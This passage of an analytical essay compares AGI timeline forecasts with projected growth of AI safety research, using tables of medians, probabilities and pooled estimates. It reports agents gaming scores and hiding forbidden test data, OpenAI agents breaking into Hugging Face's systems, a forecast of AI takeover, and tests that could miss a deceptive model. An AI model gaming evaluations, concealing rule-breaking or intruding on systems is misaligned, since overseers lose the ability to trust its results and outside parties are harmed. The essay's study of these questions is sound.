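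Others give medians for narrower milestones. Ege Erdil, who co-founded Epoch AI, has put the full automation of remote work at 2045. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does in any white-collar work. Their dates differ by 13 years partly because the milestones differ, but also because they disagree about how much current AI still lacks.

Two founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI much sooner. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years, so by 2028 or 2029. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One demanding test he has proposed is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. In November, according to Digg, Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning AI that can do the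 cognitive things people can typically do. This is a lower standard than Hassabis's, so the two forecasts are compatible.

According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted that month that AI was on pace for very rapid progress, with AIs potentially taking over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause.

Anthropic is unusual in having made an official prediction as a company. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (late 2025), Ryan Greenblatt interpreted this as AI that could automate nearly all AI research, nearly all remote scientific work at a typical company or lab, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He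 would count the prediction as false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at 6%. Using a compressed version of the AI 2027 scenario, he worked backward from March 2027 to see what would have to happen first. By September 2026, AI would have to let research engineers work about five times as fast and complete most engineering tasks that take people many months. By December, it would have to automate research engineering almost completely. He thought this was far ahead of the trend, which implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take people about 16 hours with 50% reliability, and 3-hour tasks with 80% reliability.

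Both trend figures were too low. AI reached 3 hours in the spring, more than half a year early, and METR's November estimate was up to 27 hours on harder tasks. But 27 hours is much closer to Greenblatt's 16 than to the many months Anthropic's prediction seemed to require. The assessment of engineering speed depends on whose estimate is used, since Anthropic's employees had already put their speedup at about 4x in April, while Kokotajlo estimated 2x in August. Although his forecast was slower than Anthropic's, Greenblatt thought AI at least as capable as Anthropic's powerful AI was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

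### The percentiles side by side

The table gives the dates by which each forecast reaches a given chance of the milestone. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | HLMI | 2027 | – | 2047 | – | – |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Full automation of labor | 2037 | – | 2116 | – | – |
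| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | December 2024 | HLMI | – | – | 2042 | – | – |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Full automation of labor | – | – | 2098 | – | – |
| LEAP experts, if AGI comes before 2100 | Spring 2026 | AGI, by panel agreement | – | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 | – |
| LEAP superforecasters, on the same condition | Spring 2026 | AGI, by panel agreement | – | – | 2047 | – | – |
| Metaculus | August 2025 | General AI, by set tests | – | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 | – |
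| Metaculus, in a comment at AI Futures Project | September 2026 | General AI, by set tests | – | – | February 2033 | – | – |
| Ord, in Forethought | Early 2026 | Transformative AI | about 2029 | – | 2038 | – | about 2126 |

Excluding forecasts of full automation of labor, the survey and platform medians run from 2032 to 2050. The medians from compute-anchored models run from 2027 to 2034, so the two ranges overlap only from 2032 to 2034.

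### How good are the track records?

People have long predicted when human-level AI would arrive, and most have done so poorly. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 such predictions. Experts' dates looked much like those of amateurs and those of earlier predictions that had already failed. Most commonly, people predicted that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years from when they were writing.

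In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, a drop of 27 years in only eight. The surveys therefore avoid the problem of a forecast that always stays "about 20 years" away, which would tell us little. In recent years, people who misjudged AI progress have usually expected it to be slower than it was.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest in which forecasters predicted AI's scores on several benchmarks. The best model then scored about 7% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Forecasters expected 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50%. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of academic knowledge by about ten percentage points.

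The errors about harder mathematics were much larger. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey thought AI would take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In the 2024 round the estimate was about 2054, according to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came in November 2026, about 28 years before the 2024 round's date and less than two years after respondents gave it.

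LEAP's experts did better but still expected much slower progress than occurred. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median of 60% for 2040, with a quarter of experts at 81% or higher and a quarter at 30% or lower. The event happened within about 15 months, which is more surprising than a 20% chance implies. If the experts thought success was equally likely in every year, they gave it only about a 5 or 6% chance of happening that soon.

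Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, joined the LEAP panel and gave the same event a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. In October 2026 he compared forecasts, including his own, with about 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when those leaders predicted something within six months, it was reasonable to expect it in 6 to 18 months.

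Some forecasts were far too low. Todd was more optimistic than most panelists about FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

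Todd and most other forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The forecasting record is therefore a stronger reason to move up the dates for AI capabilities than the dates for economic transformation.

### Should a bad record disqualify a source?

One problem with dropping the expert surveys and relying on the people who have been right lately is that recent results can show that a long-range forecast was too late, but not that it was too early. A forecast of 2054 can turn out too late in 2026, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2054 has passed. The long-range forecasts that have already failed since 2023 are therefore bound to include many that were too slow, even if others will turn out too fast. This doesn't excuse an error of 28 years, but a list of such errors makes the surveys look more one-sided than they may be.

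Accuracy over one year may also be weak evidence of accuracy over twenty. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025's progress about equally well, with a slight but not statistically significant advantage for those with longer timelines. Lifland and Erdil could agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about whether high scores lead to AI that can do whole jobs.

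AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that we still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional kinds of question. Sarma and colleagues note that no AGI forecasts have resolved, so there is nothing to calibrate any forecaster against. They put more weight on the fact that surveys, platforms and compute-based models have all moved toward earlier dates. That agreement is evidence, but the methods are less independent than they look, because they draw on the same people, who read the same news about AI models.

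The Millennium Prize forecasts are harder to dismiss because they were long-range and badly wrong. Mathematics is unusual in that AI can practice on problems with checkable answers, so researchers might still be right about jobs where success is hard to measure. But they could have foreseen that mathematics would be different, and they predicted that AI would reach the mathematics milestone after HLMI.

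It seems reasonable to keep the surveys but treat their medians as probably too late for capability milestones, though how much to correct them is a matter of judgment. Their long tails are more credible, since nothing that happened in 2026 rules out an obstacle that takes decades to overcome. LEAP and Ord are the best sources for that possibility because their forecasts date from 2026. The 2098 and 2116 dates for full automation of labor should not serve as deadlines, because even the researchers who ran the survey can't explain why they are so late.

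The next year should test the forecasts better than any past result has. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and Greenblatt sets July 2027 as the deadline for Anthropic's prediction. If both dates pass without such AI, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the forecasters who did best in 2026 will also have made a large error.

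## How does the verdict change when only the forecast is changed?

We change only the forecast arrival date and assume that safety research grows at the same rate whenever AI arrives. The projection starts from 600 technical FTEs at the beginning of 2025 and grows by 21% a year. It reaches 3 times the 2025 level in October 2030, 10 times in early 2037 and 100 times in early 2049. We calculated the verdicts below from the forecasters' published dates; the forecasters didn't make these comparisons.

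### Verdicts from the medians

Two more medians supplement those from the models and surveys. In 2025, a group of forecasters predicted that year's AI progress and also estimated when AI would beat people at every cognitive task. Their median was 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. An undated Metaculus listing from after mid-May 2026 gives a median of November 2030 for the first general AI system. The table includes both this median and the one a reader quoted in September, which is more than two years later.

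The rows run from the earliest median to the latest, and bold type marks the first clear "ready" in each column.

| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Median | 3 times | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | not ready | not ready | not ready |
| Kokotajlo, in Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | not ready | not ready | not ready |
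| Halstead, in the same update | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2029 | not ready | not ready | not ready |
| Lifland, in the same update | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 | not ready | not ready | not ready |
| Reruns of *Biological Anchors* | 2025 | Transformative AI | about 2030 | too close | not ready | not ready |
| Forecasters surveyed in 2025, in AI Futures Project | 2025 | AI better at every cognitive task | 2030 | too close | not ready | not ready |
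| Metaculus listing | 2026 | General AI, by set tests | November 2030 | too close | not ready | not ready |
| Kokotajlo, in AI Futures Project | January 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | December 2030 | too close | not ready | not ready |
| METR's eight-parameter model | February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | 2032 | **ready** | not ready | not ready |
| Metaculus, quoted by a reader | September 2026 | General AI, by set tests | February 2033 | ready | not ready | not ready |
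| GATE, median settings | 2025 | AGI | 2034 | ready | not ready | not ready |
| Ord, in Forethought | Early 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | ready | **ready** | not ready |
| AI Impacts' survey | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 | ready | ready | not ready |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | ready | ready | not ready |
| LEAP experts, in Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | AGI, by panel agreement | about 2057 | ready | ready | **ready** |
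| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Full automation of labor | 2116 | ready | ready | ready |

"Too close" means the inputs aren't precise enough to show whether a median falls before or after the break-even date. A date rounded to 2030 could be before or after October. If growth is counted from September 2025, when McAleese made his estimate, the threefold break-even date also moves to June 2031, later than Kokotajlo's December 2030. The LEAP date of 2057 accounts for the 20% chance the panel gives to AGI not arriving this century.

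For the tenfold requirement, the verdict changes from "not ready" to "ready" between GATE's forecast of 2034 and Ord's of 2038. It is "not ready" under Metaculus and all the compute-based models, and "ready" under Ord and both kinds of expert panel. For the hundredfold requirement, the verdict is "ready" only under LEAP and under forecasts of full automation of labor, which is a poor deadline for safety work. A "ready" verdict for the hundredfold requirement also requires 21% growth to last until 2049, long after past growth stops being a good guide.

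The three requirements are examples from a wide range in which the verdict depends on the forecast. At 21% annual growth, capacity would be 1.6 times its 2025 level in mid-2027 and about 450 times that level in 2057. Any requirement between those figures can get either verdict, depending on the forecast chosen, even without using the dates for full automation of labor. The upper figure would mean about 270,000 researchers.

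Some of this disagreement comes from the milestones. The same Metaculus listing gives September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI system, which has to meet an easier standard. With the threefold requirement, that date leads to a clear "not ready", whereas the verdict using the date for general AI is too close to call. But different milestones can't explain most of the spread. Kokotajlo and the LEAP panel both forecast AI that outperforms highly skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, and their medians are about 26 years apart. LEAP also requires that a company sells the system and that panelists agree about it, which could account for a few of those years. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, working in the same organization with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

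The wording of a survey question can change the verdict. In the 2023 survey, one form of the HLMI question gave a median of about 2040 and the other about 2057. Grace and colleagues assigned the two forms at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions. Safety would miss the hundredfold requirement with the 2040 date and meet it with the 2057 date, while the tenfold verdict is "ready" with both.

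### Verdicts as probabilities

A median turns every forecast into a yes or no. If F(t) is the chance that the milestone arrives by date t, the whole distribution gives

P(ready) = 1 − F(t∗)

where t∗ is the break-even date. "Ready" here includes futures in which the milestone never arrives.

Forecasters usually publish only a few points on their curves, so most of the values have to be interpolated. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast needs no interpolation for the tenfold requirement, because he gave a 24% chance of arrival after January 2037, which is almost exactly the break-even date. The Metaculus listing gives a 75% chance of general AI by October 2036, shortly before that date, so the chance of being ready is just under 25%.

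For the others, the calculation draws a straight line between the nearest published points:

- **Ord** gives about a 20% chance within five years, so by early 2031, and 50% by 2038. The line between them puts arrival by early 2037 at about 45%, leaving a 55% chance of being ready.
- **The 2023 survey** gives HLMI 50% by 2047. A reply in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* adds that the survey gave 25% by 2032. Interpolating gives 33% by early 2037 and a 67% chance of being ready.
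- **LEAP's experts** gave 20% by 2039, once we allow for the chance that AGI never comes this century. They published no earlier point, so the calculation spreads that 20% evenly from spring 2026. The chance of being ready is 83%.
- **Halstead** gave the automated coder 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 and 90% by January 2050, which leaves 19%.
- **Lifland** published nothing between his August median of January 2030 and his 90% date of October 2070. A straight line gives 43%, but arrival is probably more likely early in such a long gap than late. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale of years from August 2026 gives 32%.

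The same methods give the values for the other two requirements. A range means either that the two ways of interpolating give different results or that the forecaster published too little to narrow it further.

| Forecast | Milestone | 3 times | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | under 10% | under 10% | under 10% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 37% | 19% | 11% |
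| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 52% | 24% | 10–24% |
| Metaculus listing, 2026 | General AI, by set tests | 51% | just under 25% | under 25% |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | 47–49% | 32–43% | 20–31% |
| Ord, early 2026 | Transformative AI | 82% | 55% | 38–45% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | HLMI | 79% | 67% | just under 50% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI, by panel agreement | 93% | 83% | 62% |

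For the tenfold requirement, the medians put Kokotajlo and Ord on opposite sides. Their probabilities are 24% and 55%, so each thinks the other's verdict has a substantial chance of being right. Ord argues in Forethought that much of the debate about timelines arises because people worried about AI talk about the serious chance of transformation within a few years, while more cautious people say that 10 to 20 years is likelier. Both claims can be true of a single probability distribution.

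The dates for full automation of labor are an extreme example. In the 2023 survey, the median for full automation was 69 years later than the median for HLMI. But full automation had a 10% chance of arriving by 2037, so safety has about a 90% chance of meeting the tenfold requirement first, compared with 67% for HLMI. Most of the 69 years fall after the break-even date, so they don't affect whether safety is ready in time.

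Medians can also hide disagreement. In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians both gave "not ready" for the tenfold requirement. Kokotajlo's distribution put the chance that this verdict was wrong below 10%, while Lifland's put it at least three times as high. A funder deciding whether to pay for a ten-year research program would care about that difference.

The table omits the November update because its authors' headline forecasts stop at the end of 2027, but those forecasts still limit the chance of being ready. Its authors put a 35 to 65% chance on top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, when projected safety capacity is 1.8 times the 2025 level. If readiness requires more than that, the chance of being ready is at most 65% under the lowest of these estimates and at most 35% under the highest.

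### Pooling the forecasts

Someone who doesn't want to choose one forecaster can average several. The usual method is to average the probabilities for each date, giving each forecast a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1:

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃

The AI Impacts surveys already average everyone's forecast curves with equal weights. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on the 2016 round, calls the result a "mixture" distribution. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts also mix results from the three ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, with each author choosing the weights. Ord thinks mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable option.

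Take three forecasts from the first half of 2026: Kokotajlo's, Ord's and the LEAP experts'. Their chances of being ready for the tenfold requirement are 24%, 55% and 83%, so with equal weights the pooled chance is

(24 + 55 + 83) / 3 = 54%

Pooling the same three forecasts gives 76% for the threefold requirement and about 40% for the hundredfold one. If Kokotajlo gets 60% of the weight and the others 20% each, the tenfold figure falls to 42%. If LEAP gets the 60% instead, it rises to 66%. The pooled chance falls to 50% when Kokotajlo gets about 42% of the weight and Ord and LEAP split the rest equally.

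Averaging the medians is a poor substitute for pooling the probabilities, because LEAP's very late median shifts the average much more than it shifts the pooled probabilities. The three medians are December 2030, 2038 and about 2057, which average to 2042, but the pooled distribution reaches a 50% chance of arrival in about 2039. Some forecasting groups use the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging probabilities. Here that gives 55%, so the choice of formula hardly matters, though it would if one forecaster were nearly certain.

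Deciding whom to include also sets the weights. Adding the 2023 survey as a fourth equal member raises the chance to 57%, while adding the Metaculus listing instead lowers it to 47%. Adding the survey would also give academic AI researchers extra weight, since LEAP already includes computer scientists. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents, so a different mix of countries would have changed the survey's median.

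I don't see a good way to decide how much weight each forecaster should get. Predicting benchmark scores accurately is a weak reason to give a forecaster more weight. As Epoch AI notes, people can have long timelines simply because they think the scores are a poor measure of progress toward HLMI. People who expected fast progress have the better record for 2026, but mostly on near-term capabilities. The pooled forecasts are also for different events, so 54% is only a rough estimate of the chance that "very powerful AI", however these forecasters define it, will come after early 2037.

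Pooling also makes a verdict less sensitive to one forecaster's change of mind. If Kokotajlo's 24% dropped to 10% and nothing else changed, the equally weighted result would fall only from 54% to 49%. This protects against one person's mistake, but it is a disadvantage if that person has noticed something important that the others missed.

### Changing the growth rate and the requirement

The growth rate and the requirement are uncertain too. The next table shows the chance of being ready under the three pooled forecasts when these inputs are changed one at a time. The forecast varies across each row, and the other inputs vary down each column.

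| Growth per year | Requirement | Break-even date | Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Ord | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 10 times | early 2037 | 24% | 55% | 83% |
| 15% | 10 times | mid-2041 | 10–24% | about 47% | 75% |
| 40% | 10 times | late 2031 | 44% | 77% | 91% |
| 21% | 3 times | October 2030 | 52% | 82% | 93% |
| 21% | 100 times | early 2049 | 10–24% | about 40% | 62% |

Changing the growth rate from 15% to 40% moves the break-even date by almost ten years and raises the chance under Ord's forecast by about 30 percentage points. Changing the requirement from 100 times to 3 times moves the date by more than 18 years and raises the chance under Ord's forecast by about 42 points. With the tenfold requirement and 21% growth, switching from Kokotajlo's forecast to LEAP's adds 59 points. Switching milestones has a smaller effect when the same source dates both. Replacing HLMI with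 full automation of labor adds 23 points for the tenfold requirement. Replacing Metaculus's weakly general AI with general AI adds at least 26 points for the threefold requirement, because Metaculus gives a 75% chance of the weaker system by November 2029.

The forecast usually matters most, followed by the requirement, the growth rate and the milestone. This order depends on the range used for each input. The requirement varies 33-fold because nobody knows how much safety work is enough. For someone confident that it lies between 3 and 10 times, it would matter less than the growth rate. The forecasts could also be further apart than in this table. If the automated coder is the deadline, Kokotajlo's August forecast gives less than 10%.

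We can also ask what growth rate would reverse each tenfold verdict. Capacity reaches ten times its 2025 level by a date T if growth is at least

g = 10^(1 / (T − 2025)) − 1

To be ready for a milestone at the end of 2027, the field would have to grow by 115% a year. The required growth is 47% for Kokotajlo's December 2030, about 36% for METR's 2032 and about 27% for GATE's 2034. The "ready" verdict under Ord's median requires growth of at least about 19% a year, and the one under the 2024 survey's median requires at least 14%. The more conservative estimates of past headcount growth ran from 15 to 26% a year. Within that range, only the verdict for Ord's forecast changes, though the thresholds for GATE and the 2024 survey are just outside it.

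Faster growth would change more verdicts. On the path that begins at 60% growth and levels off at 20 times the 2025 size, capacity reaches ten times the 2025 level in late 2030. The verdict is then "ready" for the METR, GATE and September Metaculus dates, and it becomes too close to call for Kokotajlo's December 2030. Capacity on the same path reaches three times the 2025 level in mid-2027, so the threefold requirement would be met in time even if an automated coder arrived in November 2027. But with so many newcomers, three times as many people would probably get less than three times as much done. The hundredfold requirement is never met on this path because the assumed ceiling is too low.

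An unknown requirement can be averaged over in the same way as an unknown arrival date. Someone who thinks the requirement is equally likely to be 3, 10 or 100 times would put the overall chance of being ready at about 30% under Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, 59% under Ord's and 79% under LEAP's. Treating the requirement as uncertain narrows the gap between the highest and lowest results a little, but it is still almost 50 percentage points.

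### What would the same forecaster have told us a few years ago?

The verdict can change even for a reader who keeps to one source, because sources revise their forecasts. The next table isolates the effect of these revisions by applying the same break-even dates to older forecasts. Nobody could have made these exact calculations in 2020, because McAleese's count came later.

| Source | Successive medians, with the date of each forecast | 3 times | 10 times | 100 times |
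|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2050 (early 2020), 2030 (November 2020), 2027 (December 2022), 2028 (April 2025), December 2030 (January 2026), July 2029 (April 2026) | ready in early 2020, too close that November, not ready from 2021, too close in January 2026, then not ready | ready until late 2020, then not ready | ready until late 2020, then not ready |
| Lifland, AGI | 2060 (2021), 2050 (July 2022), 2038 (January 2024), 2035 (mid-2024), 2031 (April 2025), 2035 (January 2026) | ready, though barely in April 2025 | ready until mid-2024, then not ready | ready until 2024, then not ready |
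| AI Impacts surveys, HLMI | 2061 (2016), 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023), 2042 (2024) | ready | ready | ready until 2023, then not ready |
| Compute-based models | 2053 (2020), 2043 (2023), about 2030 (2025) | ready, then too close in 2025 | ready, then not ready in 2025 | ready until 2023, then not ready |

The median dates for the first two compute-based models come from Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which compares Cotra's original model with Davidson's version of it. Rounding or different settings can move these medians by about three years, which is not enough to change any verdict in the table.

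Kokotajlo's largest change, a drop of 20 years, may partly reflect a change of milestone, because his November 2020 date referred to the point of no return instead of AGI. AI Futures Project also inferred his median of 2050 from a 40% chance he gave for 2040. Even so, someone following his forecasts would have changed both the tenfold and the hundredfold verdict within one year.

Lifland's tenfold verdict changed in the first half of 2024, when his median moved from 2038 to 2035. In his notes for AI Futures Project, he writes that he has forgotten why he made that change, but thinks it was partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. That is a fragile basis for deciding whether a whole research field will be ready, though it can be a sensible reason to update if those people know more. Another three-year change in April 2025 would have made no difference to the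 verdict, because his median was already well before 2037.

The surveys were more stable, and their tenfold verdict never changed even though the HLMI median fell by 19 years between 2016 and 2024. This is partly because their dates started far from the break-even date, and another drop of just over five years would reverse the verdict. Each survey round also asked a largely new set of people. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that an aggregate can move because different people answered, even if nobody changed their mind.

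The Metaculus median moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to April 2033 in February 2026, when Longterm Wiki saved a copy of the page. This changed the threefold verdict from "not ready" to "ready", even though AI models were improving quickly during that year.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks forecasts from individuals, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Dario Amodei, and from the Metaculus crowd. Most moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 several moved them later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The comparison is loose, because the forecasters defined AGI differently and the chart's creator had to guess some of their uncertainty ranges. But the shared movements mean that pooling the forecasts offers little protection against errors the forecasters have in common, such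 as underestimating AI progress for the same reasons.

The November 2026 revision is the most important recent change in the forecasts and the hardest to judge, because outsiders can't check most of the data behind it. It rests mainly on METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is very worried herself, agreed that the debate most urgently needs more and better evidence.

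This uncertainty matters most for low requirements. The verdict on the tenfold requirement was already "not ready" under Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts, so accepting the November update only makes that verdict more likely. The verdict on the threefold requirement was too close to call under his January forecast for top-expert-dominating AI and under the Metaculus listing. If such AI arrives in 2027, safety research growing at 21% a year will have reached less than twice its 2025 size.

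## Is the growth of safety research independent of when AI arrives?

The growth of safety research and the date AI arrives probably affect each other, but changing the forecast while holding growth at 21% a year treats them as unrelated. AI progress draws people and money into safety research, and AI systems now do some of that research. Forecasts influence how much people invest, and companies or governments can delay the milestone. A future where AI arrives in 2028 may therefore differ from one where it arrives in 2045 in more than the number of years available for hiring.

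### Does faster AI progress attract more safety researchers?

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 offers a rough test, because the field should have grown faster afterward if visible progress attracts people. McAleese's counts don't show this. His original figures for 2016 and 2022 imply growth of at least 35% a year before the release, compared with 26% a year after it. The field added about 300 people between 2022 and 2025, as many as in its whole earlier history, but this isn't evidence of faster growth, since a field growing 26% a year doubles in three years.

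The counts are poor evidence of a change in the growth rate, because McAleese later more than doubled his estimate for 2016. New organizations are better evidence. Nearly half of the roughly 215 technical FTEs at organizations founded after 2022 were at three evaluation groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute. The British government probably would not have set up such an institute before ChatGPT made AI a political issue.

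OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a more recent example from inside one company. The weeks of work that OpenAI's researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. If that pace lasted a full year, the increase would be about 135%. Growth picked up significantly after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of the increase came from existing researchers switching topics, which is much faster than training newcomers. No company can keep reassigning researchers at that rate for long, but faster AI progress probably also brings alarming incidents sooner.

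So safety research probably grows faster in futures where AI arrives early, but it may still not grow fast enough. If the field grew by 21% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow almost sevenfold in 2027 to reach ten times its size at the start of 2025.

The same link could slow the growth of safety research if AI arrives late. If AI progress stalled for a decade, some funders and students would lose interest. With the LEAP experts' date of about 2057, the verdict for the tenfold requirement is still "ready" if safety research grows by at least 7.5% a year. For the hundredfold requirement, the minimum is 15.5%.

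### How much safety research can AI do?

A headcount measures capacity well only if output per person stays the same. If AI changes that output, capacity is

S(t) = H(t) × m(t)

where H is the number of researchers and m is the output of each one, compared with 2025. The projections so far have set m to 1 for every year.

OpenAI's figures suggest that m is already above 1 for many kinds of research. The estimated share of two-to-four-hour tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The completion rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI cautions that part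 of the rise may come from researchers handing over different tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026).

A 46% success rate doesn't mean that researchers get 46% of their time back, because they have to check the results. Suppose a researcher hands over every task, checks each result, and redoes the failures by hand. If s is the success rate and q is the time spent checking, as a fraction of the time the task would have taken, then

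m = 1 / (1 − s + q)

With s at 46% and checking that takes no time, output rises by a factor of 1.85. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the task, the factor falls to 1.27. If it takes 46% as long, the researcher gains nothing. This calculation is simplified, since researchers can choose which tasks to give to AI and a failed attempt may still be useful. But it shows why AI could speed up safety research less than other research if safety results take longer to check.

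Two experiments in 2026 tested AI on safety research directly. In one, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a small-scale stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude then worked for five more days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the method on a production model.

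The other experiment had stronger checks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten known problems, such as deception, flattery and obeying hidden instructions. For each problem, five agents proposed training methods, tested them on small models and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

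Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven problems that people attempted, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

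Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others had hidden their use of forbidden test data.

If these tools doubled every safety researcher's output, the break-even date would move earlier by one doubling time, or about 3.6 years. The tenfold requirement would be met in mid-2033 instead of early 2037, and the hundredfold requirement in mid-2045 instead of early 2049. The verdict would change to "ready" for the tenfold requirement under GATE's date of 2034, and for the hundredfold requirement under the 2023 survey's date of 2047. A doubling wouldn't be enough for the earliest dates. AI would have to make each researcher 5.6 times as productive to meet the tenfold requirement by the end of 2027, or 3.2 times as productive to meet it by Kokotajlo's date of December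 2030.

### The same tools speed up capabilities research

Companies use the same agents to make AI more powerful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the measured figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was sure that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, but warned that the underlying index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

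If AI doubled the pace of both safety and capabilities research, safety research would benefit on balance only if the milestone were otherwise less than about 7.3 years away. Doubling safety output is equivalent to 3.6 years of growth, while doubling the pace of capabilities progress halves the time left before the milestone. The 3.6 years gained would outweigh the two years lost if the milestone were otherwise four years away, but not the five years lost if it were ten years away.

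Many of the compute-based forecasts include AI's help with building better AI, but the headcount projection doesn't include AI's help with safety research. Comparing the two therefore makes safety look less ready than it should, at least for the kinds of safety work that AI can do.

### What is hard to automate?

AI helps least with work whose results are hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research has more of this work than capabilities research does. A capabilities team can train a model, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. An alignment team can't safely test whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the opportunity, so it has to test weaker models or use artificial situations, then judge how much the results reveal about the real case.

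Combining the evidence is difficult too. Suppose five tests would each miss a deceptive model 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if there is a 5% chance that they share a flaw that makes them all fail, the chance rises to about 5%, more than 150 times as high. Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared flaws to be more common when copies of one AI do most of the research, because the copies have the same training and blind spots.

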